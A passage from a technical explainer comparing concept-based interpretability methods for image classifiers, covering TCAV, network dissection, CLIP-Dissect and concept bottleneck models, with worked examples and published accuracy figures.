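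They get the concept vector by subtracting the average activations of random images from those of the concept images, and then average over positions. This leaves one number p_i for each channel. The heatmap has the same form as Grad-CAM's, with these numbers as the weights:

concept region = ReLU(Σ p_i F_i)

where F_i is the activation map of channel i. De Santis and colleagues don't rescale each heatmap to its own brightest point. They fix the scale in advance, with an upper limit based on typical high values in the concept images and a lower limit based on those in the random ones. A photograph without stripes should then give a dark map for "striped".

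If z is 1 for concept images and 0 for random ones, the difference between the averages equals cov(x, z) / var(z), the formula for an encoding direction. But the heatmap uses this difference to detect the concept, and a trained probe can do that better, as one did for sex in the animal re-identification network.

For the contribution, De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for dividing an output among its inputs. They apply it to activations instead of pixels. Starting from a baseline in which every activation is zero, they raise all activations in proportion until they reach their real values, and average the gradient of the class score z along the way:

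IG = F ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇z(αF) dα

In practice they take 300 steps. The entries add up to the image's class score minus the baseline's. For the zebra photograph with activations (4, 3), the first activation gets 4 × 3 = 12 and the second gets 3 × (−3) = −9, for a total of 3. Unlike the derivative at the end of the path, integrated gradients show that the two activations together raised the score.

De Santis and colleagues then drop the negative entries and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 for the class whose score has risen most above the baseline. They weight each channel by p_i, after setting negative weights to zero and scaling the rest so that the largest is 1, then multiply by the heatmap and sum the results. In the example, the entries 12 and −9 become 1 and 0, and the weights (4, 3) become 1 and 0.75. If the heatmap is 1, the contribution of "striped" is 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.

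A different concept with the weights (1, 0) would also get a contribution of 1, so the contributions of several concepts don't add up to the class score. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to overlapping concepts, such as "car" and "wheel". Because Visual-TCAV drops the negative entries, it can only report contributions of zero or more. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that "yellow" counted against "indigo bunting", which Visual-TCAV could not show. A user would have to notice the effect by asking about "goldfinch" instead.

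De Santis and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they knew what the network should rely on, and Visual-TCAV matched that ground truth more closely than TCAV did. Explaining one image at seven layers took them one to two minutes, and averaging over 200 images of a class took five to thirty minutes.

### TCAV compared with the mapping

| | TCAV | Visual-TCAV | Mapping onto CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
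| Data for a new concept | Example images, sometimes as few as 30, and random images | The same | A phrase, once the mapping exists |
| Concepts it can name | Any that a user can collect pictures of | The same | Any that CLIP recognises |
| Scope | One class | One image, or a class by averaging | One image |
| Region | None | Heatmap on a fixed scale | Heatmap traced back from the concept score |
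| Evidence that the output depends on the concept | Sign of the class score's derivative | Integrated gradients of the class score | None until someone edits the activations |

TCAV does better on the last row because every score involves the classifier's own later layers. Its evidence is still indirect, because the concept vector is a direction for reading the concept, and editing the activations along such a direction didn't help in the chess experiment of Doumanoglou and colleagues.

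TCAV is also safer for concepts that CLIP handles badly, such as signs of disease in a retina. A doctor can supply 30 pictures of aneurysms more easily than anyone can check how CLIP represents the word. The choice of pictures can also introduce errors, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two collections can give nearly unrelated directions for the same concept, but the user can at least inspect the pictures.

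The mapping is better than TCAV when the user has one puzzling photograph and doesn't know which concept to test. Testing 300 candidate concepts would require 300 sets of pictures with TCAV, but only 300 phrases with a mapping. The two methods also combine well, because the weights that an affine mapping assigns to a phrase can replace TCAV's concept vector. TCAV's derivative then shows whether the class score responds to that concept.

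### Labelling single channels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines one channel at a time to find the concept that fits it, whereas TCAV starts with a concept and looks for its direction.

The Broden dataset, compiled for network dissection, merges five collections of annotated images. Its 1,197 concepts include 468 kinds of scene and 47 textures, and these labels apply to whole images. Annotators labelled most other concepts pixel by pixel, while a program assigned the colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each scene has an average of 38 images, compared with 59,250 for each colour.

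Labelling a channel takes four steps:

1. Run all of Broden's images through the classifier and collect the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area M with the annotated area L of each concept.

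The comparison uses intersection over union, with the areas summed over all relevant images before the division:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a channel marks 10,000 pixels, the dataset has 50,000 pixels of wheels, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 3,000 / 57,000, or about 0.053, so the channel can be labeled a "wheel" detector even though 70% of the area it marks shows something else and it misses 94% of the wheel pixels.

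Network dissection can also miss large concepts, because a channel that marks 0.5% of all pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than about an eighth of them, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the labelling with looser thresholds and found that more channels matched colours and textures. The labels of two channels changed from "painting" and "horse" to "brown". They prefer the strict threshold because it shows what a channel selects most sharply. But the classifier's next layer also receives the weaker activations, so "horse" describes only part of what the channel passes on.

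Crowd workers checked the labels on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to recognise places. They approved 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions written by people. These figures cover only channels that people could interpret, which was 194 of 256 in the last layer. In one disagreement, people described a channel as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled it "crosswalk".

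### Are single channels the right unit?

An earlier study had found no difference between single channels and random combinations of them, which would mean that a label for one channel says little. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the 256 original channels. The later layers can undo a rotation, so the network could classify just as well. But the number of different concepts that matched some channel fell by 80%, evidently because training had aligned some concepts with single channels.

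This rotation would not affect an affine mapping, since the mapping's weights can absorb it. That makes the mapping more robust, but also unable to distinguish a concept that has its own channel from one spread over the whole layer.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the study, only a small fraction of channels exceeded an IoU of 4% with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched a channel.

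Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that researchers should study channels in combination. A layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so the concepts must share them. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learn one weight per channel from Broden's outlines:

M(x) = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k])

The bracket is 1 where channel k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Network dissection is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

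On AlexNet, the combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. When the task was to recognise whether a concept was present anywhere in an image, it did at least as well for 85% to 90% of concepts at every layer. Most of the concepts on which it did worse were rare or very small. Of the 133 concepts it recognised less well in the last convolutional layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples.

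In the last convolutional layer, outlining worked best with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The colour result fits badly with Kuroki and Yamasaki's suggestion that a few channels are enough to represent a colour. CE-FAM's poor colour regions may be due less to the number of channels than to their weights, which come from predicting CLIP's embedding of a whole image and not from outlines. However, the two studies used different networks, and CE-FAM also draws on earlier layers.

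Channels also respond to more than one concept. One channel in AlexNet responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the channels in the first layer were the best match for at least 20 concepts each. Labeling a channel "horse" hides this sharing, as does showing the images that activate it most. For many pictures of dogs, the best "dog" channel never exceeded its threshold, whereas the learned combination of channels gave a sensible outline for most of them.

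The weights can also show how concepts relate within the network. The weights for outlining "dog" were most similar to those for outlining "cat", while the weights for recognizing "dog" were most similar to those for recognizing "muzzle". *NeurFlow* (2025) extends the study of combinations across layers. It selects the channels that matter most for a class, groups them by shared visual features, and examines how groups in neighbouring layers interact.

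### Replacing the outlines with CLIP

Network dissection and Net2Vec both depend on expensive outlines, and neither can correctly label a channel that responds to a concept missing from Broden. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the outlines with CLIP. It takes any collection of images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English, and computes CLIP's similarity between every image and every word. It also records the channel's average activation for each image, then labels the channel with the word whose similarities across the images best match those activations.

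This requires no mapping from one network's space to the other's. Each channel and each word has one number per image, so they are directly comparable. The rule for comparing them matters a great deal. The best of the four that Oikarinen and Weng tried uses only the 100 images that activate the channel most:

score = log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The second term penalises words that also fit the top images of the layer's other channels. Without it, a vague word could score highest for every channel. Mean-centring serves much the same purpose in the mapping.

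Each unit in the final layer stands for a class, so the names given to these units can be checked against known answers. With ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the list, the method named 95.0% of ResNet-50's final-layer units correctly, compared with 15.9% using plain cosine similarity. On a scene-recognition network, it named 58% of the units correctly and network dissection named 44%, although only network dissection had access to the labels. The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while network dissection took more than four hours.

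Hidden channels are harder to label than output units, which are trained to match a class. In a check of 500 randomly chosen channels, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%. Oikarinen and Weng also note that their method sometimes returns a higher-level concept than fits the channel, and that some channels may be too complicated to describe in a single word. Averaging the activations over the image discards position, which makes colours and textures harder to label.

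Much of a label can come from CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng labelled ResNet-50's final layer with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures that contains no birds, and still got 22 of 59 bird species right. They identified the unit for one species of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP evidently responded to the same resemblance in those pictures as ResNet-50 did. A label can therefore be correct even when none of the example pictures show the concept, so looking at them may not reveal whether the label is right.

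WWW, the other labelling method that Kuroki and Yamasaki compared with CE-FAM, comes from a 2024 paper by Ahn, Kim and Kim. Its name stands for "what, where and why".

### Network dissection compared with the mapping

The original network dissection can identify only concepts that annotators have outlined. CLIP-Dissect needs as little labelling as the mapping and accepts any word, but it shares CLIP's weaknesses. For a bird classifier, Broden would offer "head" and "red" but probably not "red stripe on the head", and CLIP may not recognise that phrase.

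The labels describe the network rather than any one photograph, but Zhou and colleagues show how to apply them to a single image. If the class score is a weighted sum of the channels' activations, each labelled channel n adds w_n x_n, its weight times its activation. They rank the channels by this product and use each one's activation map to show where in the image it responded. When a classifier of human activities classified one photograph as "gardening", the top channels were detectors for "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". It misclassified another photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables", apparently because a channel for tables had responded to the ground.

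For a channel just before a linear final layer, the product w_n x_n is exactly the amount by which the class score would fall if someone set the channel to zero. The calculation uses no mapping or estimated direction, so network dissection gives clearer evidence of dependence for these channels than a concept score does. However, the evidence is about the channel, and the channel's label may be wrong. If the "plate" channel also responds to round flower pots, the product still correctly measures the channel's effect, but that effect can't be attributed to plates alone. In earlier layers, a channel's label is no evidence that the channel affects the output. To test that, a user would have to switch the channel off and run the classifier again, as with the mapping.

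The comparison is closest for regions. Kuroki and Yamasaki's tests favoured single channels for colours, and CE-FAM for other concepts and for the vision transformer. Channel labels therefore suit convolutional classifiers and concepts that have their own channel, while a mapping suits concepts spread over many channels. Researchers can also compute channel labels once and reuse them for every image.

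The methods also fail differently. If no channel matches "red stripe", network dissection returns no detector for it, so the user knows that the method hasn't determined whether the classifier encodes the concept. A mapping returns a score for every phrase, even if the classifier has never encoded the concept.

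## Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes its output from those scores alone. TCAV, network dissection and the mapping onto CLIP instead look for concepts in a classifier that learned its task without them, so they need a further test of whether the output depends on the concepts found.

### Two stages, trained in three ways

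Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into the output ŷ. Almost any network can take this form. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a training term that pushes each unit to match one labelled concept.

If f is linear, each concept's contribution is its score times its weight. Suppose the score for "Northern Flicker" is 2 × "red stripe" + 3 × "dotted belly" − 4 × "crest", and a photograph of a Northern Flicker has concept scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The species scores 0.2 + 2.7 − 0.8 = 2.1. If another woodpecker scores 3.0, the model gives the wrong label, and the low concept score for "red stripe" may be why.

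There are three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values. In use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once. It minimises the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

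Koh and colleagues tested all three on CUB, with 112 bird attributes as concepts, and on knee x-rays, where ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs lead to a grade for arthritis from 0 to 3:

| Model | Wrong bird species | Error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

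The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the x-rays, probably because doctors use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the weaker results of independent training to f learning from perfect concept values but having to work with imperfect ones. However, independent training keeps the scores closest to what people mean by the concepts.

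Concepts can also make a model less sensitive to misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto one type of background, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Each species had appeared against only one type of background during training, but each attribute had appeared against many because several species share it.

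### Correcting a concept by hand

A user who can see the red stripe in the example can change its score from 0.1 to 1. This raises the "Northern Flicker" score from 2.1 to 3.9, and the label changes to "Northern Flicker" if the other woodpecker's score doesn't depend on the stripe.

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their labelled values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially only after several such corrections. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

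Correcting the concept values worked best after independent training, where f had learned from true values. It slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ, evidently because that model's scores did not represent the concepts they were named after.

Koh and colleagues regard the ability to correct a concept as the main advantage of bottlenecks over probes. A probe may find a combination of activations that predicts "red stripe", but the user still doesn't know how to change the stripe and nothing else. Later experiments have weakened this objection. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected concepts into ordinary networks with mostly the expected results, though they had to choose the neurons and replacement values carefully, whereas the user of a bottleneck changes one number.

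### Turning an existing classifier into a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training images, which few datasets have. Post-hoc bottlenecks, introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, start from a trained classifier instead. As Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) describe in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, one removes the classifier's final layer, freezes the rest, and trains a linear probe for each concept on roughly a hundred example images. The probes' weights form a matrix C with one row per concept. Multiplying C by an image's embedding z gives the image's concept scores, and a new linear layer learns to predict the class from these scores.

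Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free bottlenecks, which don't need the example images. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) explains that the language model GPT-3 proposes concepts for every class, and CLIP scores each training image against each concept. A linear layer learns to reproduce CLIP's scores from the frozen classifier's activations. A final layer then predicts the class from the concept scores. Most of its weights are zero, so each class depends on few concepts.

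The first half of this method is nearly identical to the mapping, and Moayeri and colleagues used their own mapping to build a small bottleneck from 28 attributes. With the mapping, the classifier's original final layer still produces the label, whereas a bottleneck uses a new final layer trained on the correct labels rather than on the original classifier's answers.

The explanation therefore applies to the new model. Suppose the original classifier labels an indigo bunting "goldfinch", but the bottleneck model built from it predicts "indigo bunting". The bottleneck model's concept contributions explain why it predicted "indigo bunting", but not why the original classifier predicted "goldfinch".

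Published accuracies set a minimum for how often this happens. Benou and Riklin Raviv list 76.7% on CUB for the original classifier, 59.6% for the post-hoc bottleneck and 74.3% for the label-free one. If those figures come from the same photographs, the original and the post-hoc bottleneck must give different labels for at least 17.1% of them. The true share is probably higher, because models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Even when the labels agree, the original may have relied on information that the concept scores don't capture. Training the new final layer on the original's answers would bring the two closer, but the explanation would still describe a model that imitates the original.

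### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names express. Suppose two woodpecker species both have a red stripe. Joint training can lead g to score the stripe 0.95 for the first species and 0.75 for the second. A user would read both scores as "present", but f can use the difference to separate the species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a direct test on the knee x-rays, using bottlenecks with a single concept. The jointly trained model predicted the grade far better than a predictor given the concept's true value, so its concept score must have carried information beyond the concept. Independently and sequentially trained models performed about as well as the predictor given the true value.

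Training the stages separately doesn't prevent leakage when the list of concepts is long. With enough independent scores, a final layer can recover the original classifier's output whatever the concepts are called, as it did with "teapot" and "red stripe" in the two-channel network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite earlier findings that about half as many concepts as activations can be enough, even if the concepts are random words. The label-free bottleneck for CUB has 370 concepts for 512 activations. Its final layer uses only some of the concepts for each class, which reduces leakage but may not remove it.

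De Santis and colleagues therefore compare bottlenecks that use equally few concepts per decision. They multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total. If the products are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is 3, because the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10. When the count averaged five, the label-free bottleneck reached only 58.1% accuracy on CUB, which means that much of its usual accuracy comes from many small contributions that a user would not read.

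Labelling can also cause leakage. VLG-CBM, a label-free method, uses an object detector to mark concepts, but it marks each concept only in images of the classes the concept is assigned to. A concept marked in only one class is almost a class label. When De Santis and colleagues gave this method random words as concepts, it still came close to the original classifier's accuracy with one or two concepts per decision. Checking every image for every concept removed this effect.

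### Taking the concepts from the trained model

A list that people or language models write in advance may omit what the task requires. De Santis and colleagues, working partly at MIT, instead take the concepts from a trained classifier. Their method, M-CBM, has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the classifier's activations from a set of units of which only a few are active at a time. Each unit is a candidate concept.
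2. Show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, ten pictures that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. Train a concept layer on those marks, then a final layer with few nonzero weights.

De Santis and colleagues included the third step because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit responds to, and they didn't want to use the units themselves as the bottleneck when their names might be wrong.

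With an average of five concepts per decision, M-CBM came much closer to the original classifiers than the label-free method:

| | Bird species (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

The remaining loss is 3 to 7 points. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that models without a bottleneck still perform better.

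M-CBM reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. On CUB, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when decisions used three to five concepts, but the difference almost disappeared at ten or more. The concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's marks on new bird photographs with an average AUROC of 0.90. This shows that the concepts are learnable, but not that GPT-4.1 marked them correctly.

A short explanation can help people find and correct a model's mistake. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, mainly because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". The concept was absent, and setting its score to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

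M-CBM is closer to the original classifier than other bottlenecks because its concepts start from the classifier's activations. But its concept layer learns from GPT-4.1's marks and its final layer from the correct labels, so M-CBM is also a new model. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) finds concepts in CLIP's embeddings in a similar way, then asks a language model to give low scores to those that describe the background, and discards the low-scoring concepts. This filter makes sense for building a better classifier, but if the original classifier relied on backgrounds, it would remove the concepts that explain that classifier's output.

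### Concepts that come from the wrong place

A bottleneck guarantees that the output depends on the score for "white throat", but that score may not depend on the throat. Aysel and colleagues tested post-hoc bottlenecks on CUB by ranking each photograph's concepts by score times weight and checking the top one against the annotations. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Overall, the top concept was present in only 49.3% of the photographs, and in 55.4% of those that the model classified correctly.

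That result may make the bottlenecks look worse than they are. A negative score multiplied by a negative weight is positive, so the absence of a white throat can properly count in favour of the redstart, but the benchmark would record this as an error. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of the photographs. The weights for "black eye colour" are harder to justify. Across the 200 species, the team found a cosine of −0.63 between these final-layer weights and the annotators' values, so the weights tended to have the wrong sign.

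The concept locations were also poor. Aysel and colleagues made a heatmap for each concept from the activation maps and its probe's weights, then checked whether the brightest twelfth of the image contained the centre of the correct body part. For the most important concept, it did in 13.3% of cases, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed region of that size. The brightest half of the image contained the centre in 59.0% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

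Models that learn from concept labels for every image may not perform better than post-hoc bottlenecks, which do without them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the labels. Koh and colleagues had cleaned CUB's noisy annotations by majority vote. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of crows, every crow photograph got the label "black wings", even one that showed only the head.

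These class-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues matched the class-level labels about 97% of the time. Annotators' mistakes explain some of the gap, but the easiest way for a model to reach 97% is to recognise the species and report its usual attributes. The attributes visible in a photograph don't identify its species nearly as well. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the individual annotations alone, the best recognised 37.5% of the species, while ordinary bottlenecks exceed 70%.

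To find the source of the extra accuracy, they limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. They froze the scores and trained a linear probe to predict the species from them:

| Area available to a concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
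| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Concept accuracy fell by about 5 points from the first row to the second, while species accuracy fell by 29. Most of the class information in the ordinary scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch that shows the concept. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may have had other effects too. Joint training on the 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy to 55.0% and lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, as one would expect from leakage.

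Small patches also show exactly where each score comes from. With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Its strongest patch lay near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best guide to a bird's species, and with class-level labels, the species determines every attribute. When the researchers trained the same design on individual annotations, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though t
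ails and legs remained below 10%.

Blurring parts of the bird led to the same conclusion. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring any other part lowered the scores of its own concepts by only 0.135. A user who looked at a tail and corrected its score would therefore be overwriting a score that the model had based on the head. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test such corrections, and they tested locations only on their own patch-based model, because ordinary bottlenecks don't produce comparable maps.

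A concept embedding model is a popular variant that passes a whole vector for each concept to the final layer. In the blurring test, blurring the relevant part changed this model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear probe on the model's scores recognised 69.7% of the species, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. The vectors evidently contain class information that the scores don't, so the bottleneck no longer guarantees that the prediction depends only on the scores a user can read.

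### Building location into the model

Two designs from 2025 train the concept scores to depend on the right region of the image. In one, Benou and Riklin Raviv draw a red circle at each of 49 positions in every training image, which makes CLIP's embedding reflect mainly the circled area. A linear layer then learns to reproduce CLIP's concept scores at each position from the classifier's activation maps. The model averages each resulting concept map into a score that its final layer uses, so the maps are part of the computation.

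A user can also correct a concept in just one region of an image. When a model labelled a photograph of traffic lights "parking meter", Benou and Riklin Raviv raised the values of the concepts "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the area of the lights, and the model then gave the right label.

In a test on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the maps reached an average intersection over union of 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM. However, the concepts in this test were the names of the classes, so the result is little evidence of how well the maps locate parts such as bills and tails. The activations at each position can also depend on distant parts of the image.

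In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) learn a prototype for each concept, which is a vector that represents a typical patch showing the concept. CLIP's scores for cropped patches guide which prototypes can match which patches. An extra training term makes each concept score depend on the positions that resemble its prototype. This changes the classifier's own weights as well as its final layers.

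On CUB, the brightest region contained the right body part for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% for the label-free bottleneck. The improvement was much larger on a dataset of cars, from 38.3% to 71.6%. But when Jeon and colleagues blacked out the part a bird concept referred to, the concept's score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% for the label-free model. Scores run from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as the neutral value, so even a score that depended only on the blacked-out part wouldn't fall to zero. Still, much of the evidence for a concept seems to lie outside its region.

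### Concept bottlenecks compared with the mapping

| | Concept bottleneck model | Mapping onto CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Usually lower, by an amount that depends on the method and the number of concepts | Unchanged |
| What the output uses | Only the concept scores, if nothing else reaches the final layer | Unknown until someone edits the activations |
| Adding a concept | New labels or CLIP scores, and a retrained final layer | A new phrase |
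| Classifier already in use | A new model replaces it | A side branch runs next to it |

A bottleneck doesn't have to reduce accuracy. With no limit on the number of concepts per class, the spatial bottleneck of Benou and Riklin Raviv reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original classifier. But explanations with many concepts are hard to read and allow more leakage, so a bottleneck that matches the original's accuracy may explain less.

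The guarantee on the second row is the best reason to choose a bottleneck. With a linear final layer, the contributions add up exactly to the class score (apart from a constant), without any need to estimate directions or choose replacement activations. The guarantee covers only the second stage. De Santis and colleagues point out that the first stage remains a black box, with no systematic way to check whether it learned the intended concepts or something that occurs alongside them. The mapping has the same problem. Koh and colleagues also consider adding a direct path from the image to the output when the list of concepts is incomplete. This could recover accuracy, but the output would no longer depend on the concepts alone, and correcting a concept may not have its full effect.

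Adding concepts to a concept bottleneck model has become cheap. In M-CBM, naming and marking a concept costs about 16 cents, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. But adding concepts still requires retraining the final layer, which can change how much the old concepts contribute and which labels the model gives some images.

For a classifier already in use, the choice depends on whether its owner wants to replace it or explain it. A concept bottleneck model would need testing like any other new model before it replaced the classifier. It also can't explain the old classifier's past decisions, because it might have decided differently.
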